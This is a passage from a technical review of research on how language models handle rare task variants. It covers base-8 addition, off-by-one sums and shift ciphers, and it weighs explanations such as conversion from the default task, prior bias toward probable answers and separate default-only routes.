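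Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on how the model solves the default version. If it calculates 25 + 56 by a method that works for all base-10 numbers, conversion extends a real skill to new bases. If it remembers an answer, as in the example with dogs and headphones, conversion only lets it use that memory on more problems. Either way, the model carries over any mistakes it makes under the default rule, and it needs a familiar version to convert to, which a new task might not have.

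### Off-by-one addition

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) provides evidence that models sometimes do work in this order. The researchers showed models a few sums, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, without explaining the rule, then asked for 3 + 3. The answer that fits the pattern is 7, one more than the ordinary answer.

Six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters could all do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples. The numbers ranged from 0 to 999, and the correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't copy it. With eight examples, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect.

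To trace the extra step, Ye and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 9B two prompts about single-digit sums, one with ordinary sums as examples and one with off-by-one sums. During the off-by-one run, they replaced one attention head's output with its output from the ordinary run and let the change reach only a chosen later part of the network. If the model's preference then moved from the off-by-one answer, 7, back toward the ordinary answer, 6, that head had helped to add the 1.

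This led them to 18 heads in three groups. At each example answer, eight heads attended to the equals sign just before it. The model has already prepared the ordinary answer at the equals sign, so these heads can detect that 3 appeared instead of the expected 2. At the last equals sign, six other heads, which the researchers call function induction heads, attended to the example answers and carried the "add 1" operation over to the new sum. Four heads in the last two layers helped determine the output, though their exact role is less clear.

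With 16 examples, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from the ordinary run, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Setting the six function induction heads' outputs to zero or to an average also restored ordinary addition, so the effect doesn't depend on information from the ordinary run.

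Each head performed only part of the operation. One raised the score of the next number up, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and others lowered the score of the unchanged number or the one below it. The researchers tested the heads together by adding the outputs of these six and three weaker ones while the model processed a prompt that only repeated numbers, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". This shifted the model's preference from 3 toward 4.

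The timing also fits conversion. Ye and colleagues measured the model's provisional preference between the two answers at each of its 42 layers. The ordinary and off-by-one runs differed clearly only after layer 25, which suggests that the model added normally first and then changed the result. Llama 3.1 8B followed the same order when it added months as numbers and then mapped 14 to February.

The account is incomplete, since the 18 heads recovered 78.4% of the shift in preference from 6 to 7 and the researchers left the role of the MLP layers for later work. They found similar groups of heads in three other models. In Llama 2, however, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding 2, and the model got only 6% of single-digit sums right.

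Learning to add also doesn't automatically give a model this ability. Ye and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on ordinary sums, with five examples in each prompt. It scored 98.3% on new ordinary sums and 0.7% on off-by-one sums.

### The same heads in base-8 addition

The six heads also mattered for other tasks with a familiar first step. These included adding 2 to every sum, answering a multiple-choice question with the letter after the correct one, and a simple cipher that shifts letters through the alphabet. In each case, replacing the heads' outputs sharply reduced accuracy on the altered task and made the model give the ordinary answer more often.

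They also mattered for addition in base 8. Ye and colleagues gave 32 solved sums, such as 25 + 16 = 43, to Gemma, and used only sums with two-digit results in both bases. For these sums, converting the ordinary answer only requires adding 2 when the right column carries. The researchers tested 100 prompts for each of three cases, and the table gives the results as percentages.

| Total of right column | Correction | Correct in base 8 | Base-10 answer | Base-10 answer without the six heads |
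|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | none | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| 8 or 9 | add 2, changing both digits | 16 | 68 | 100 |
| 10 or more | add 2, changing the right digit | 14 | 83 | 100 |

The last column is the best evidence that Gemma solved the default version first. Without the six heads, the model gave the correct base-10 answer to every sum, so ordinary addition was working throughout and these heads supplied the correction. In the product formula, $D$ is 1 and $t$ is about 0.15 when a correction is needed.

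Gemma could learn to add 2 to every sum, but it usually failed to learn to add 2 only when the right column carried. Ye and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can hide an unintended shortcut. Sums like 60 + 16, which is 76 in both bases, would inflate Gemma's score. Gemma would score about 15% on a test that leaves them out, as Wu and colleagues' test does.

These results also make it harder to treat default answers as evidence of prior bias. When the right column carried, about 89% of Gemma's wrong answers were the ordinary base-10 sum. A pull toward familiar answers would produce these errors, but so would solving the problem in base 10 and failing to convert the result.

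It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-4. Gemma had to infer the rule from examples and answer at once, whereas GPT-4 was given the base in the prompt and could write out its steps. A model that writes out its steps can convert the numbers themselves, which would be hard if it had to answer at once.

### Conversion in written reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes convert in their visible reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* prints two attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on DeepSeek's reasoning data, to add 66 and 50 in base 7. In the first, the model added column by column. It correctly computed 6 + 5 as 4 with a carry of 1, but then left out the 4 and answered 116.

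For the second attempt, the researchers forced the model's reasoning to begin with "Okay". This time the model considered converting to base 10, worked out that the numbers were 48 and 35, added them to get 83 and started to convert back. It then tried adding the original numbers directly in columns, got 146, and noted that the two methods agreed. Its final solution showed only the column addition, so a reader who skipped the reasoning wouldn't know that it had converted.

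Starting responses with "Okay" raised accuracy on arithmetic in unfamiliar bases by up to 60%. Conversion can't account for all of this gain, because the opening also led models to check their work and backtrack more. In the printed example, the model used conversion mainly to check its direct addition, so it had both methods available.

In another case, conversion exposed a mistake. *Thought Anchors* (2025) analyzes a model's response to the question of how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit stands for four bits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The model first arrived at 20, then converted the number to base 10, got 419,430, and detected the conflict with its earlier answer. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning from different points, the sentence that began the conversion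 proved important, which suggests that the written conversion affected the outcome.

In a response in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the model goes through base 10 even though an easier route exists. Asked to rewrite the base-4 number 11023 in base 8, it converted the number to 331 in base 10 and then correctly to 513 in base 8. It could have avoided multiplying and dividing by writing each base-4 digit as two bits and regrouping the bits in threes, one group for each base-8 digit. Because the task itself asked for a conversion, the example shows only a preference for base 10 as the intermediate step.

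These are single responses that researchers chose to print, so they don't show how often models convert. Larger collections of responses could show this. Liu and colleagues generated 1,600 responses for every combination of model, base, operation and length, but scored only the final answers. One could also search the GPT-4 responses that Wu and colleagues released for signs of conversion. A response that converts 27 + 62 should contain 25, 56 and 81, numbers that column addition doesn't require.

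## Experiments that separate the explanations

Each of the four explanations has a formula with two unknowns, so all four can reproduce GPT-4's two accuracies on two-digit sums, which were 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

| Explanation | Formula | Values that fit both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Partial abstraction | $D = p^2$, $C = q^2$ | $p = 0.99$, $q = 0.62$ |
| Prior bias | log-odds of $D$ are $s + b$, log-odds of $C$ are $s - b$ | $s = 1.8$, $b = 2.2$ |
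| Default-only route | $C = g$, $D = g + (1 - g)\,m$ | $g = 0.39$, $m = 0.97$ |
| Conversion | $C = D \times t$ | $D = 0.98$, $t = 0.39$ |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Testing 100,000 sums instead of 1,000 would make the values in the table more precise, but it wouldn't favor any row over the others.

The correlation between $D$ and $C$ doesn't separate the explanations, because under every formula both accuracies rise when the task gets easier. Testing another level of difficulty adds two scores but also two unknowns, unless the explanation requires something to stay fixed across levels. Longer sums could count against some formulas only because we assumed that something did stay fixed, such as GPT-4's reliability per column.

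Adding a digit to a sum both adds steps and makes the answer rarer in ordinary text. Switching from base 9 to base 16 gives the model a more common rule, but it also introduces letters as digits. A better test would vary the number of steps, the frequency of the rule and the probability of the answer separately. The table shows how accuracy should change if a model worked in only one of the four ways.

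| Explanation | More steps | A more common rule | A more probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial abstraction | falls | rises, because the model has had more practice | no change |
| Prior bias | falls if the evidence gets weaker | rises, and errors under rare rules tend to follow a common one | rises, and errors tend to be probable answers |
| Default-only route | falls under rare rules, but much less under the common one | jumps at the common rule, even if it needs many steps | no change, unless the route consists of stored answers |
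| Conversion | falls as the rule gets further from the familiar one | highest at the familiar rule and nearly as high at its neighbors | no change |

Comparing rules by frequency alone is a poor test of the explanations, because all four predict the highest accuracy under the most common rule. The test is better if the most common rule also needs the most steps.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one $k$ places later in the alphabet, returning to "a" after "z". To decode a message, one moves each letter back $k$ places. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, a letter with number $x$ becomes

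$$(x - k) \bmod 26.$$

With a shift of 13, "fgnl" decodes to "stay". The letter f is number 5, and moving back 13 places gives −8, which wraps around to 18, the number for s. The same method works for every shift $k$, much as column addition works in every base.

The shift of 13, or "rot-13", is popular because applying it twice returns each of the 26 letters to itself, so the same operation encodes and decodes. People on internet forums use it to hide puzzle answers and spoilers. Rot-3 is also well known because Julius Caesar used it, and rot-1 is the simplest example for a tutorial.

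In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted examples of each shift cipher in C4, a public collection of web text. Rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13 were the most common. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12. These counts only approximate how often each shift appears in a closed model's training data, but Wu and colleagues had no such counts for their tasks.

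One can decode a rot-$k$ letter by going back $k$ places or forward $26 - k$, so the shorter way takes $\min(k, 26 - k)$ steps. That is 1 step for rot-1 and rot-25, and 12 for rot-12 and rot-14. Rot-13, the most common shift, needs the most steps, 13. The answer can be any string of letters, so a researcher can also vary its probability without changing the shift.

### Common and rare rules

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary news sentences at each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and gave one example but didn't ask for intermediate steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and 51% in rot-13, but less than 3% at every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% in rot-13 and none at any other shift.

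GPT-4 scored 2% on rot-2. Rot-2 takes one more step than rot-1 and one fewer than rot-3, so if errors built up with each step, GPT-4 should have decoded between 76% and 82% of the sentences. Default-only routes for the three common shifts explain the low score much better than a single procedure for all shifts does.

GPT-4's scores on the three common shifts don't follow the order of their frequency, since it did worst on rot-13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents than C4. The number of steps could also be responsible, since the scores fall as the shift grows from 1 to 3 to 13.

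They found similar gaps between common and rare versions of other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | Translate into an invented variant that adds "-uv" | 39 | 13 |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Calculate $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ | Calculate $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 33 | 0 |
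| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse | 80 | 32 |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | Sort numbers in descending order | 82 | 80 |

The last row is a control. In C4, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as its reverse, but mentions of ascending and descending order differ by a factor of only 1.5. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, so its trouble with reverse alphabetical order probably didn't come from having to reverse an order.

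The formula $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so GPT-4 may have seen many of the formula's outputs in training. But when the formula changed, GPT-4 didn't always give the Fahrenheit answer. In one example with $x = 328$, it answered 457.6, while the correct answer under the rare formula was 490.2 and the Fahrenheit answer would have been 622.4.

McCoy and colleagues regard the gap between default and counterfactual conditions as a special case of this frequency effect. Frequency can vary even where there is no default, as with linear functions, some of which are more common than others.

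### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by using three sets of sentences. The first contained the news sentences. For the second, they replaced some words with improbable but grammatical ones, and for the third, they shuffled the words of the second set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the least probable, although every letter required the same shift in both sets.

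The effect also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one. The same change lowered its accuracy at translating Pig Latin into English from 83% to 28%.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and

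$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output}).$$

Only one sentence can produce a given rot-13 message, so for a perfect decoder the first factor would be zero for every other sentence and the second wouldn't matter. For a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for other sentences too, so the second can determine which sentence the model outputs. In the evidence-plus-bias account, the first factor is the evidence and the second is the bias.

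Suppose "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of "building a bridge of their". The model will then answer "owl" only if its decoding of the cipher favors "owl" over "own" by more than 1,000 to 1.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this sentence and on others in which they had replaced one word with a similar but improbable one. GPT-4 answered "own". Both models gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. These errors are equivalent to default answers, as prior bias predicts.

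When a model knows a rule less well, the second factor should have more influence. Under rot-10, GPT-4's answers often had almost nothing to do with the message. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another was a version of the "quick brown fox" sentence. Turning a rot-10 answer into the correct one took 68 single-character edits on average, compared with 3 for rot-13.

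Not every error was a common phrase. Under rot-2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the message had "decision", although "decryption" is the rarer word. The prompt was about ciphers, which probably made "decryption" more likely.

McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve and use that description to predict its errors, however the model solves the problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses their work as an example of this kind of explanation, which cognitive scientists call computational-level analysis. Good predictions at this level are compatible with many different mechanisms, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate these two factors.

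### Seven-letter words at 25 shifts

The models in these experiments answered without written steps, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a model works through the letters one at a time. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied this with single words in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*.

They made seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens, so that differences in tokenization wouldn't affect the results. They used GPT-2 to estimate each string's probability and sorted the strings into five groups by that estimate. The most probable group contained words like "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained nonsense like "xcbrouw". They then encoded 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, producing 12,500 items.

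They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest version of Llama 3.1. The three showed similar trends, and the detailed analysis covers only GPT-4.

With one solved example and no intermediate steps, GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts. When the example showed how to decode each letter on its own line, average accuracy rose to 32%. Accuracy was higher still with a third prompt, which listed each letter's number and had GPT-4 convert letters to numbers, subtract the shift and convert back.

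The fourth prompt used numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 had to shift a sequence of them in the same way, using the formula with mod 26, and it was almost perfect at every shift. It could therefore do the arithmetic, so its errors with letters must come from something the number task leaves out. One possibility is finding a letter's place in the alphabet, the same kind of lookup that Webb and colleagues blamed for failures on letter-string analogies. Another is a bias toward familiar words, since a sequence of numbers doesn't spell anything.

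With letters, accuracy depended on all three factors.

- Steps: accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered toward 25, as it should if GPT-4 could count in either direction and sometimes slipped.
- Frequency: accuracy jumped at 13, although rot-13 needs the most steps.
- Probability: under rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 26% of the least probable strings and 70% of the most probable.

The fall in accuracy with the number of steps fits partial abstraction, the jump at 13 fits a default-only route, and the effect of probability fits prior bias. The results don't support the idea that models convert from rot-13. A model that did this could decode rot-12 by decoding it as rot-13 and then moving each letter forward one place. Accuracy should therefore have risen as the shift approached 13, but it kept falling up to a shift of 12.

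At shifts of 20 to 23, many of GPT-4's wrong letters were the ones it would get by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. This suggests that it sometimes mixed up the two ways of decoding a letter, which is a procedural error rather than a bias toward familiar words.

Shifting a letter 13 places forward or 13 places back gives the same result, so GPT-4 couldn't get rot-13 wrong by choosing the wrong direction. Some of the extra accuracy on rot-13 may come from this rather than from practice. But this can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-2 in the earlier experiment, so frequency must still matter.

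### Correct steps and wrong answers

GPT-4 wrote down a letter at each step before giving the whole word, so Prabhakar and colleagues could check the steps and the final answer separately. The table shows the results for rot-4 and rot-13, with 100 strings in each row. The steps count as correct if their seven letters spell the right string.

| Shift and strings | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
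|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, most probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, least probable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, most probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, least probable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

The probability of the string had little effect on GPT-4's accuracy in the steps. Under rot-4, GPT-4 got all seven letters right for 26 of the probable strings and 21 of the improbable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under rot-13, it got them all right for 16 of each.

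But GPT-4's final answers under rot-4 were right for 53 probable strings and only 8 improbable ones. When the steps nearly spelled a real word, GPT-4 could often recover the word. With nonsense strings, its answer was wrong two thirds of the time even when its rot-4 steps were correct. GPT-4 therefore seems to favor probable text mainly when it puts the answer together, and much less while it decodes the letters.

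The evidence-plus-bias formula predicts that a more probable answer raises the log-odds of a correct response by the same amount at every shift. The odds of a correct response were about 7 times as high for the most probable strings as for the least probable under rot-13, and 13 times as high under rot-4. With 100 strings in each group, these figures aren't clearly different.

The nonsense strings are also better evidence for a default-only route than any pair of accuracies. When its written steps were wrong, GPT-4 still gave the right answer for 19 of 84 nonsense strings under rot-13, but for only 1 of 79 under rot-4. A bias toward real words can't explain an answer like "xcbrouw", and GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorized the rot-13 form of such a string. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that under rot-13 GPT-4 could also decode the text directly, without using its written steps.

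If we take the written steps as the general route, these counts give a direct estimate of $m$ in the mixture formula, 23% under rot-13 and 1% under rot-4. GPT-4 got all seven letters right less often under rot-13 than under rot-4, so it seems unlikely that its failed steps were closer to correct under rot-13, often with only one wrong letter, and therefore easier to repair.

Frequency probably helped with the individual letters as well. Under rot-4, GPT-4 got all seven letters right about 23.5% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 81% per letter. If it shifted each letter one step at a time, with the same independent chance of error at each step, rot-13 would take thirteen steps per letter instead of four, and GPT-4 would get all seven right less than 1% of the time. It actually did so 16% of the time. It may have learned pairs such as f and s in training, so that it doesn't need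 to count through the alphabet.

### Changing the written steps

Prabhakar and colleagues also changed the prompt to find out what the written steps contributed. In one version, GPT-4 had to go through the letters as before but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In another, they told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. Accuracy fell in both cases to about the level of the prompt with no steps, so GPT-4 needed the decoded letters in the text, and extra computation alone wasn't enough.

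Without the letters, many of GPT-4's answers were words such as "encryption" and "decoded", or other common computing terms. With little evidence about the message, it again gave words that were probable after a prompt about ciphers.

Mistakes in the worked example hardly mattered. GPT-4 did about as well when the example replaced each decoded letter with a random one, or when the prompt described rot-13 but the example used rot-14. It can't have learned the decoding rule from random letters, so the example must have prompted it to write one letter at a time, using knowledge it already had.

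This makes it more plausible that the worked sums in base 9 also led GPT-4 to use a method it already knew, though Wu and colleagues didn't test sums with deliberate mistakes.

### What the regression adds

To test the three factors together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. If $P$ is the probability of a correct answer, the model has the form

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 O + \beta_3 F + \beta_4 k + \beta_5 \min(k, 26 - k).$$

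$I$ and $O$ are the log probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to the coded text and the correct answer, $F$ is the frequency of the shift in C4, and $k$ is the shift. The term with $k$ alone represents a model that only counts backward, and the last term represents one that counts in whichever direction is shorter.

The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps all had statistically significant effects. The paper doesn't give the coefficients, so readers can't tell from the regression which factor mattered most.

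The thousands of answers also provide less evidence for frequency than their number suggests, because they cover only 25 shifts and every answer at a given shift has the same value of $F$. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the other common shifts are also easy, so only rot-13 clearly separates frequency from the number of steps. A regression that treats each answer as an independent observation can therefore greatly overstate the evidence from that one shift.

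Even if its coefficients were known exactly, a regression like this couldn't identify a mechanism. A positive $\beta_3$ could mean that GPT-4 had a separate route for rot-13, that it used one procedure with more practice at that shift, or that it was biased toward reading any cipher as rot-13. All three would raise accuracy where $F$ is high. Counting wrong steps followed by right answers is more informative because it separates two stages of the process. The test with asterisks is better still because it intervenes on one of those stages. But both only test behavior. Showing that GPT-4 had two routes would require tracing them inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the two routes Haiku used to get from "Dallas" to "Austin".

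### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to solve problems through a long chain of thought. Because this training rewards correct reasoning as well as predicting text, it might have removed the effects of probability. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the 2023 study with a preview version of o1 from September 2024.

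On the original pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did almost equally well on both versions. It joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. But a difference between tasks can be hard to detect when both scores are this close to 100%.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with "i", so o1 had to compare later letters. It now did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also compared rot-13 with rot-12, and found that o1 was similarly accurate on both when the answers were ordinary sentences but better on rot-13 when the answers were less probable. Rot-12 takes one fewer step, so the number of steps can't explain why o1 did worse on it.

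The probability of the answer still had a large effect. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also did better with more probable answers in the other three tasks McCoy and colleagues tested for this effect: decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list and moving misplaced articles.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length. In the cipher and acronym tasks, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. In the Pig Latin, linear function and sorting tasks, the length hardly differed. A model can therefore do extra work on the rare version even when its accuracy is the same, but the length doesn't show what that work was. For a rare cipher, it could be a conversion, more checking, or several failed attempts.

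McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the effect of probability. The model could be biased toward probable text as it writes each word, as earlier models were. It could also be biased toward chains of thought that lead to a probable answer, because such an answer looks more plausible. If so, longer reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove the bias and could even strengthen it.

### Later tests with ciphers

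Tests from 2025 and 2026 show large improvements with ordinary words, but they don't vary all three factors. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) used the most probable group of strings from Prabhakar and colleagues, with 25 strings at each of the 25 shifts. The paper tests a method for writing prompts, but the table gives the average accuracy it reports, in percent, for a simple request to reason step by step.

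| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 93.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 97.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4 |

At high effort, o3-mini made 10 errors on 625 strings. Even if all ten were on a single shift, its accuracy there would be 60%, and it would be perfect on the other 24 shifts. So with probable words, neither a rare shift nor a large number of steps can have had much effect on most of its scores. By contrast, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them.

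The weaker models in the study still had trouble with particular letters and shifts. Under rot-10, GPT-4o often confused the positions of s and t in the alphabet, which is a lookup error rather than a bias toward familiar words. Chen and colleagues found that instructions generated from a few sample questions helped most at the less common shifts, perhaps because they explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet.

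The prompt could also lower scores for reasons unrelated to decoding. With the instruction to choose a strategy first, o3-mini's accuracy at high reasoning effort dropped from 98.4% to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format.

Written steps remained important for GPT-4o. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o listed every letter mapping and decoded the text correctly. When asked to encode a text, it wrote no steps and got it wrong. With letters shifted by 12, it got 36% of natural texts exactly right in the best of three conditions.

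*CipherBank* (2025) found frequent mistakes with people's names in two harder ciphers, including the Vigenère cipher, in which the shift changes from letter to letter. Names are harder to predict from context than most words, so answer probability could explain these mistakes. But the same ciphers also caused many reasoning failures, and the benchmark didn't vary the probability of the names separately.

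*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measured bias toward particular rules by giving three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings and asking which shift had produced them. A random string offers no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model should assign them all equal probability. All three models favored some shifts over others, and their preferences differed.

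This amounts to setting $s$ to zero in the evidence-plus-bias formula and measuring $b$ directly. It shows that a model can be biased about the rule as well as the answer. But the prompts in the other cipher experiments named the shift, and a bias that appears when the rule is unknown may have little influence once the prompt states the rule. Cheng and colleagues say that their Bayesian model summarizes the preferences and isn't meant to describe how the network works.

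Chen and colleagues used only probable strings in their rerun, so it doesn't show how answer probability affects newer reasoning models. With o1, rot-12 was harder only when the answers were less probable. Testing o3-mini or a later model on the nonsense strings at all 25 shifts would show whether the gap between common and rare rules has closed or is just too small to detect with ordinary words.
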